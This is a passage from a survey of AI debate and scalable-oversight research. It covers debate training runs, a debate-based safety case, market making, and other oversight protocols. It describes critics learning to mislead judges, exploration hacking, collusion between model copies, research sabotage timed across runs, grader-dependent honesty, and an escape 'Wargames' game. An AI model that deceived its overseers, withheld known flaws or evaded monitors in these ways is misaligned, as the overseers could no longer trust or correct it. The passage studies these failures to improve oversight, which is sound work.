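Kenton and colleagues stress that the difficulty of the problems matters. When a model can already solve most of them, a critic has few real errors to find. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 10% of debates, and must mislead the judge to win more. If 65% are right, it can win up to 35% honestly. Training on harder problems therefore rewards finding real errors more, although it can still reward lying.

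The length limit probably mattered too. At 768 tokens, it was several times the length that Kenton and colleagues allowed for critiques, and their critic dominated the debate when they set no limit. The judges also differed in strength. Because the studies differed in several ways, nobody can say which difference mattered most. A direct test would repeat one of the experiments several times, each time changing only the difficulty of the problems, the length limit or the last speaker.

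Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Wells and colleagues tracked the share of right verdicts, which drops quickly when a judge becomes too harsh. Kenton and colleagues tracked MCC, which can stay positive as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. They also compared debate with a baseline in which the proposer hacked the judge, so "less reward hacking" is relative to that baseline and doesn't rule out hacking by the critic.

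In both studies, the proposer's answers improved, and debate did better than training a proposer alone with a weak judge. But neither study produced an honest critic, since both critics learned to attack right answers. Both studies used mathematics, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. On subjective questions, the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one.

Judging only final answers also made the judge's task harder. A solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number, so when a critic found a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to decide whether the answer was wrong. If a serious flaw were enough for the proposer to lose, the judge would only have to check the flaw, but the proposer would lose some debates in which its answer was right.

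### Rewarding the critic for being right

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic could do better by keeping the solutions fixed and training only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic could therefore learn to recognise errors that it had trouble convincing the judge of, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

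Another option is to check the critic's claim separately instead of asking the judge whether the critic was persuasive. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) does this for factual writing and programming. A critic names one specific requirement that an output probably violates, and an external validator checks whether it does. The result is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the output. Capital letters and false confidence don't help the critic, because its reward depends on what the validator finds.

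Wu et al. report that their method produced more accurate text and code than exhaustive checking or a reward model. They also found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues' result. The method only works if the validator can reliably check the requirement, so weak supervision is still a problem, but for a smaller claim. This helps when an error shows up in one testable place, but less when it is spread across a long argument.

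A protocol with better incentives may also be hard to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long stories. They trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, and updated it five times for each prover update, roughly as the theory recommends.

Training improved almost nothing. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often split a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave many of these subclaims a probability near 50% even though it could read the story.

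Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. That is true, but their claim that scale wasn't the only cause of the failure is harder to support. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so its results don't show how optimisation would affect the protocol. The debates were also shallow, and the stronger model's verdicts were noisy. They recommend first training the estimator alone on clean subclaims, then training the two models together only once the estimator's probabilities are reliable.

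## What must hold for debate to produce an honest system

Debate training has so far improved models' answers without making their critics honest. A developer who wanted to rely on a model trained this way would need an argument that its remaining errors can't do serious harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what that argument would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

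In the sketch, a model slightly more capable than people does AI research inside the company that built it. The model works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. They don't ask it questions that depend on values. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking data. "Honest" here means only that its answers are correct.

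The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

### Arguments that a model never tries

If both debaters play nearly as well as possible, neither could earn much more reward by changing its strategy. Buhl and colleagues would support this claim with a proof that models with realistic amounts of computation can play this way, and with training records showing that more training brings little extra reward. The developer would also have to show that the debaters had found the best strategies rather than getting stuck at mediocre ones.

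The hardest part is getting training to find the equilibrium. Computers can do this quickly for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but there are too many possible debates to list. A model may also know something only as an intuition learned from many examples, and have trouble turning it into an argument. Buhl and colleagues had no good evidence that ordinary training would overcome such obstacles. They guessed that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them.

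Suppose a critic knows two objections to a sabotaged experiment. A complaint about the sample size wins 40% of debates. Pointing to a line of code that leaks the test answers would win 90%, but the critic never mentions it, perhaps because it doesn't want people to learn how to spot such leaks. If all the critiques that the trainer compares are about the sample size, training only improves how the critic makes that complaint. Training for longer may not help. Even an objection that the critic raised once in a million debates would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in a run of 50,000. The reward would still level off, so training would seem to have finished.

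The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. This is an easier target than proving that a model isn't scheming, because the developer only has to ask whether more reward was available. In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get a robust guarantee, but they had several ideas:

- Take many samples from a model the developer trusts and keep the best. If these arguments win more often than the trained debater's, the debater may be holding back. A trusted model is probably weaker, however, so finding nothing better wouldn't prove much.
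- Freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing well. But an opponent that was withholding the same argument would produce the same result.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Deliberately create models that hack their exploration, and test which training methods force them to stop.

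All of this assumes a reliable judge. If the judge is easy to fool, wider exploration also finds better ways to fool it.

### Debaters that are copies of each other

A critic can expose only what it knows. In online comments about prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that a debater shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar opponent that can see its thoughts or context. If one debater is much stronger or works very differently, it can find arguments the other can't answer. The theory therefore favours debaters that are copies of one model, but copies are more likely to share blind spots and interests.

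If neither copy has learned that a statistical test is invalid for small samples, the critic won't object when the proposer uses it on one. The judge will probably accept the result, and training will reward the proposer for using the test. A critic from another company might notice the error, but it might also lack knowledge that a copy would have. A supervisor could use both critics, though the theory would apply only to the copy.

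Shared interests are a different problem, because the critic knows about the flaw and keeps quiet. A zero-sum reward penalizes the critic for this, but a single model that plays both sides loses nothing overall, because one side gains whatever the other loses. In the example of the leaked answers, silence lowers the critic's chance of winning by 50 percentage points and raises the proposer's by the same amount, so the model's average reward doesn't change if it plays each role equally often.

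Training can still break this arrangement, but only if the model writes a critique that mentions the leak at least once. That critique would get a much higher reward than the others in its group, so the trainer would reinforce it, and the model would soon mention leaks more often. A zero-sum reward makes collusion unstable, but without an exploration guarantee the developer can't know whether training ever tested the collusion.

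### From good play to correct answers

People can't directly check many of the model's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counter-argument and has a simulated human judge consider every branch. Running this process would take far too much computation. A debate follows only one branch, but strong debaters choose it by anticipating what would happen on the others. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

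For debate to give correct answers, it has to agree with the exhaustive process almost every time, and the exhaustive process has to be right. Buhl and colleagues hoped to get a proof of this agreement from prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem later needed correcting. The proof covers only stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues considered this mainly a limit on usefulness, because they expected the protocol to return no answer for unstable ones.

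Even an exhaustive debate could reach the wrong conclusion, because a judge who considers each claim separately might not notice that a term changes meaning from one claim to the next, as "displacement" did in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can expose such a change, but prover-estimator debate can't. Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

The judge's systematic errors are another gap, and Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Trial debates on questions with known answers would give some evidence, though it may not carry over to other questions. In the sketch, the judge is a model that simulates human judgement, so the developer must also show that it doesn't deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The simulator doesn't have to be superhuman, so the developer could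 choose a model that does poorly on tests of deception.

Kenton and colleagues' training runs show why a developer needs evidence for both of the first two claims. Their debaters mostly stopped improving while the critic was still attacking correct answers. Training may have missed a better, more honest strategy, or bluffing may have been the best strategy against that judge, in which case better exploration wouldn't have helped.

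### Models that side with the grader

A model that performs well in training may behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 heavily trained with reinforcement learning had to pick a random odd number. It answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

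Telling a model what the grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may respond as if the statement were a trick. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often they used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points.

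They applied this method to several stages of one capabilities-focused o3 training run that included no safety training. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a longer post about the study, they used three choices of coding style and 14 sets of programming tasks. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law, the gaps stayed small and changed much less. Training therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

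The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended much less on this.

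To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. For a cheating version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had less thoroughly learned to cheat changed much less. The original gpt-oss-120b had its 33-point gap even after safety training, so such training apparently doesn't always remove the tendency. The method may not work for long, however. One of the researchers expects that more capable models might notice that the invented documents are false.

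None of these models was a debater, but the results matter for the safety case. A model that seeks only the judge's approval should use its best arguments, which would support the claim about good play. But it might be honest only while it expects someone to judge its answer, which would undermine the claim that honesty lasts after training. A model may also seek approval to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake.

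### Keeping the judge after deployment

The sketch deals with this through online training, which continues for as long as the model is in use. Debaters argue about every answer or action the model produces, and the developer regularly retrains the model on the verdicts, with the same reward as before. A model that behaves well only when a judge is watching is therefore always watched. The developer would have to show that updates come often enough, that they reach every copy, and that the model can't switch them off.

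The developer checks the finished research paper more strictly, training a version of the model to debate questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The developer then repeats the debate several times and uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of catching a false paper, all ten of ten debates would miss it about once in 1,000 times. But repetition doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors.

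In the ongoing work *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged AI research.

### How many bad actions are too many

Online training corrects a mistake only after the model has made it, so the developer has to be able to afford some mistakes. Paul Christiano called a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let *L* be the most that any single decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between updates, *T* the total number of decisions, and *ε′* the fraction of answers that are wrong even after successful debate training. Compared with a fully aligned system, the total loss then grows no faster than

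$$Lk\sqrt{T} + L\varepsilon' T$$

apart from constant factors. The first term is the cost of waiting for updates. Averaged over all decisions, it shrinks as *T* grows. The second term doesn't shrink on average, because retraining can't remove errors that the judge fails to notice.

Buhl and colleagues assume that the model uses each remaining error to do as much harm as it can. The developer then has to estimate how many bad actions effective sabotage would require, and show that the model can't take that many before the next reset. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more.

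A model trying to cause harm wouldn't spread its errors at random. It could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but its sabotage would succeed in one run out of ten. The developer therefore needs to limit errors within each run as well as on average. Frequent retraining can interrupt the sabotage if debate catches the bad actions, but it doesn't help with actions that the judge approves.

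Resetting the datacentre should stop the model from spreading a plan over many runs. But copies of one model may reason alike and so coordinate without communicating. For example, each copy might add a statement to its paper that is slightly misleading but not false enough to lose a debate. Online training could also make the model more capable, so that sabotage takes fewer actions than the developer estimated. A complete case would also have to cover malicious code hidden in the results and the model's escape from the datacentre. The sketch includes a second copy of the model that advises researchers directly and might manipulate them, and this copy would need a separate argument.

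### When one mistake is enough

The argument doesn't work for a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single action, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest having such a system propose many actions and debating them before it carries any out, but they think this would solve only part of the problem. They mainly hope that early systems, in carefully controlled conditions, could do the research needed to make later and more dangerous ones safe.

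Researchers disagree about whether any existing organisation could manage this. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's opening view that superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, is more or less beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

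Irving's optimism doesn't depend on thinking that debate already works. The safety-case sketch he co-wrote describes its argument as "not that strong with current techniques". The sketch covers only a slightly superhuman system in a low-stakes setting, so even if it succeeds, Yudkowsky could still be right about much more capable systems.

The sketch also depends on a company keeping the datacentre offline, resetting it after every run and continuing retraining even when this slows its research. Buhl and colleagues recommend regular outside checks that it does so. They chose AI research partly because they expected people to have fewer systematic biases about it than about moral or emotional questions. But in the comments, Irving called systematic human bias a big issue, particularly for automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

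## How debate compares with other oversight methods

Debate leaves the supervisor with one disputed point to decide. Other methods require the supervisor to do a different task, such as rating a whole answer, checking a list of alleged faults or combining the answers to smaller questions. Each of them fails when the supervisor can't do that task.

### Direct feedback and critique models

Direct feedback, as in RLHF and RLAIF, requires the supervisor to recognise a good answer without help. If the supervisor can't, training rewards answers that only look good. Elasky and colleagues note that human ratings are also expensive, and that developers usually collect them before training, so the ratings may describe outputs the model no longer produces. Model raters are cheaper but biased. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the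 time, but also favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves.

A supervisor can also question the model before rating its answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a model on whatever they don't know, so this result doesn't show that the participants caught the assistant's errors.

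A critique model points out faults in an answer before the supervisor rates it, so the supervisor only has to check each alleged fault. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, though the critique models also invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critique models will keep up as models improve.

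Debate and critique differ little when a model's answer only needs checking. In Elasky and colleagues' study, a single critique gave judges almost all of debate's benefit. The two methods differ more in training. A debate critic is rewarded for winning, and in both 2026 training studies this taught critics to attack right answers. A developer can instead reward a critique model for finding real faults, but this requires someone who can tell which faults are real.

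### Recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses models trained on people's preferences to help supervise more capable models. For example, a supervisor who can't assess a plan for a drug trial could first train one model to check statistics and another to find earlier trials, since both jobs are small enough to rate directly. With their help, the supervisor rates whole plans and trains a stronger model on those ratings. That model can then help with harder tasks.

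The supervisor has to be able to rate the helpers' work and combine it sensibly. Errors can also build up from one level to the next. If each of five levels independently preserved a correct judgement 95% of the time, all five would preserve it only 77% of the time.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in the same year, builds the training signal from answers to easier questions. A person splits a hard question into parts, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer in one step, then repeats the process with the improved model.

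This works only if the parts are easier than the whole. Suppose a copy asked for 6 × 7 asks the next copy for 7 × 6, and that copy asks another for 6 × 7. If the last copy guesses 44, that answer is passed back to the top, though no copy has done the multiplication. In a debate, an opponent who sees the whole exchange can point out a short loop like this.

People may also judge the parts badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their views of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Debate has the same weakness, since its judge may also see a step without its context.

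### Weak-to-strong generalisation and prover-verifier games

In weak-to-strong generalisation, the developer fine-tunes a strong model on labels from a weaker one, without using arguments. The developer hopes that the strong model will draw on what it already knows instead of copying the weaker model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that weak supervision can bring out abilities that the supervisor lacks.

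The supervisor only has to supply labels, but it matters whether the errors in them are random or systematic. Suppose a weak model labels numbers as prime or not and gets 10% wrong. If the errors are random, the true rule fits the labels better than any other simple rule, so a strong model that knows about primes will probably learn it. But if the weak model always labels numbers such as 91 (7 × 13) as prime, a strong model can fit the labels better by learning to predict that mistake.

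A prover-verifier game trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, a prover sometimes writes correct solutions and sometimes tries to get incorrect ones accepted, while a small verifier learns to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues note that this training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time.

Elasky and colleagues distinguish the aim of the prover-verifier game from that of debate, because the game rewards readable reasoning more than true conclusions. Training the verifier also requires questions with known answers. On questions without known answers, a prover might find solutions that are clear and convincing but wrong.

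### How market making turns a change of belief into reward

Market making is closer to debate. Evan Hubinger proposed it in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the market, predicts what a human judge will think after reading all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes arguments that change this prediction as much as possible. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the market to answer questions.

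For a yes-or-no question, let *p*ₜ be the market's prediction, after *t* arguments, of the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes". A simple reward for the adversary's latest argument is

$$R_t = |p_t - p_{t-1}|$$

If the judge's final probability is *h*, the market's penalty for each prediction is

$$-h\log p_t - (1-h)\log(1-p_t)$$

In the earlier example, the question is whether 37 numbers up to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. The market first predicts 0.60 for "yes". The adversary points out that the count includes 12 twice, and the prediction falls to 0.10, which gives the adversary a reward of 0.50. The judge ends at 0.05. The market's penalty is 0.90 for the first prediction and 0.22 for the second. A prediction of 0.05 would have the lowest penalty, 0.20, so training pushes the market to predict 0.05 from the start. The adversary would then gain nothing from its objection.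 A stable prediction should therefore already account for every argument the adversary can make.

In market making, the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, which can be harder than judging a debate. For example, a judge might need the total of 1,024 numbers but be able to add only two at a time. Debaters can halve the disputed range ten times, leaving the judge one number to check. In market making, the judge has no opponent's agreement to rely on and needs 1,023 additions to be sure of the total.

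The adversary could shorten this by citing the market's own predictions for each half of the list, so the judge would only have to add two numbers. This works if every prediction eventually rests on something the judge can check. Otherwise two wrong predictions could support each other, such as 9 − 4 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 9.

A half-truth can also change a belief more than the whole truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example with these numbers. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a drug damages the liver. Reports of liver damage raise this to 40%, but learning that the patients also drank heavily lowers it to 20%. Reporting only the damage moves the judge by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for reporting both facts.

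If the adversary gets another turn, it can earn 20 points by adding the missing context. Repeated rounds therefore reward corrections, but a half-truth told in the last round stays uncorrected. An adversary that tries to maximise its total reward would also mislead the judge first and correct the impression later, earning 50 points in total.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making beyond yes-or-no questions. In a related scheme for buying information, a model inspects each item and can buy further information about it. They show that the buyer must keep what it learns. For example, someone told that raw legumes are toxic might choose rice, which is less healthy. Learning that boiling removes the toxins helps only if they remember it when choosing what to eat. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe their oversight mechanism as still imperfect.

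Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without training. One copy of a model gave an answer and a probability, and another copy argued to change it. They stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. They used the model's final judgement in place of the human's.

With market making, the Qwen models' average accuracy was 6 to 10 points higher than that of their first answers on each of five datasets. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Gho and colleagues did not test a model reconsidering its answer alone, so some of these gains may come from having a second try. They also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, but do not break that result down in their main text. The copies of the model were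 not trained to mislead each other, so the experiment is a weak test of market making as oversight.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with three other games. In each one, an overseer they call the Guard plays against a model they call Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden player who is eliminating them. The villagers are the Guards.
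- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard reviews it.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model decides what happens.

The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini. If these ratings are *E*_G and *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

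$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then estimated how each rating rises with general ability, measured by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots.

The measure of success covers a chain of games. In each game, a trusted model, the Guard, oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted Guard in the next game. Oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins every game, so the chance of success is the product of the Guard's chances of winning each one.

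Adding steps can raise or lower the chance of success. Suppose both kinds of rating rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, the Guard wins a single game 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the chance of winning each game to 76% and gives a 58% chance of winning both. With three equal steps, the chance of winning every game falls to 56%, because the risk of losing the extra game outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, one step would be best, with a 9% chance of success.

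Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and estimated these success rates at a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success | Success of a Guard that plays at random |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Close to 0% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Close to 0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Close to 0% |

Debate has the highest figure mainly because its judge chooses between two answers. That figure is only 1.7 points better than guessing, so the table doesn't show that debate is the safest of the four. The estimates also get worse as the gap grows.

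The trends within each game are more encouraging for debate. On questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not better at misleading the judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while a fourth showed little change for either role. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster than Guards, but mostly because they more often produced working backdoors, which were no harder to detect.

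These figures come from models that were told, rather than trained, to misbehave. They also depend on the assumption that the steps in a chain are independent. If an overseer misses a fault because the model that trained it had the same blind spot, the chance of failure could be higher.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Judge accuracy can make useless oversight look good. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to grade-school mathematics questions more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore get over 90% accuracy on those questions even though the judge checks nothing.

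Their alternative is the agent score difference, or ASD. It compares the reward for arguing for the right answer with the reward for arguing for the wrong one. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability *p*_true and a lying one with probability *p*_false, then

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the table, the model chooses the right answer 90% of the time. The probabilities in the second row come from an example by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues.

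| Judge | Belief in a truthful model | Belief in a lying model | Average probability given to the right answer | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Slightly suspicious | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Better at spotting lies | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

OpenTrust has the highest accuracy but gives the model no incentive to be honest. This is why a training signal can be useful even when many verdicts are wrong, as it was for Wells and colleagues' proposer. A supervisor deciding whether to accept a particular answer still needs to know the judge's error rates.

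Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared several protocols on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The models arguing before the judge were stronger, and some had a calculator. The experiment used a version of ASD based on the Brier score. This version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, in four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
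| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument, as a stand-in for RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its lead over a judge with no help was modest. The gap between the judge's belief in the truth and in lies grew by about 7 to 9 percentage points. Neither extra turns nor simultaneous speeches made a clear difference.

To measure ASD, the researchers have to tell a model to argue for each answer, so the result depends on how well the model imitates dishonesty. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying scores very well, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too.

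### Letting the models settle their differences

Debaters have to keep opposing each other even when one of them has changed its mind. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July, dropped this requirement. Two models that have reached different answers independently go through up to five rounds:

1. Each reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends.
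2. Each reconsiders how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.
4. If they agree, the discussion ends.

A weaker judge then reads the transcript and answers the question. The test used 620 difficult questions, in science and other subjects, that only one of the two models had answered correctly. The table gives average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

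| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Separate arguments, no replies | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| More accurate of the two models, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% over both pairs, compared with 49.2% for debate. Debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%. Always believing the more accurate model would have scored 64.6%, but a supervisor would need to know which model that was.

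Whether disagreement resolution beat debate also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues ranked judges by how well they did without help, using the first pair of models. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

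The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and once they did, the judge had little influence. As judge, GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so in practice this is consensus debate. If both models settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge is unlikely to reject it.

The models' confidence wouldn't have helped the judge spot wrong answers either. The models could report high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers counted as 75%, 50% and 25%. On wrong answers, the models' average Brier scores were between 0.41 and 0.55, close to the 0.56 they would have received for always reporting high confidence.

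Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are both vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, but only debate gives an opponent a reason to expose it. Disagreement resolution therefore looks more useful for getting answers from models that a supervisor already trusts.

### Questioning a single model

A supervisor may have only one model, or may not trust a second one to be a reliable critic. Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) treat the conversation between a person and one model as an interactive proof. The person asks for details and checks them, and only passed checks count as evidence, no matter how convincing the model sounds.

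In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random and compares the model's reply with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, a check done correctly misses the problem with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*.

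People also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, a false claim passes it with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

A running score starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ* and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, no matter how the model adapts its answers.

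With 100 requirements, *c* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.05, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to get the guarantee, and a mistake in any one check could make a true claim fail. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

Random checks work much better when each is likely to expose an error. To check the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. Using assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person doing five of these checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. If the person did the whole multiplication instead, the researchers could guarantee only that a wrong product would pass at most 6.2% of the time, because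 one long calculation is easier to get wrong.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a procedure in which a prover breaks its reasoning into claims and a verifier challenges the weakest. In the experiments, models played both roles and no people took part. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the prover on 198 graduate-level science questions. The answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was instructed to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6.1% of its answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model.

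The same pair failed on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25.0% of its right ones. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, Gemini accepted 36.9% of the wrong first answers and 73.5% of the right ones. The verifiers chose their own challenges and did not use the running score, so these results don't test the theorem. They suggest that questioning a model helps only if the verifier knows enough to check the replies.

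*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* describes a more efficient way to check a single model, using the supervisor's control over it. The supervisor saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another. As in cross-examination, the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the supervisor doesn't reset.

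The method also requires that changing a small share of the human judgements would not change the result. Suppose a false result requires more than 5% of the judgements to be wrong. Checking 59 at random would then catch at least one wrong judgement 95% of the time, whether the task involved a thousand judgements or a million. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the supervisor needed a median of about 76 judgements from an image classifier, even for a task that contained 67 million.

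### Combining methods and comparing results

Several of these methods can be combined. Prover-verifier training could make debaters' arguments easier to follow, and debate verdicts could provide better labels for weak-to-strong training. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) suggests adding cross-examination to market making. A supervisor could also let models settle minor differences, hold debates only on the disagreements that remain, and check a random sample of the answers they agreed on.

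Combined methods can still share errors. If the debater, the critique model and the market all learn from the same raters, they may all exploit a false belief those raters share.

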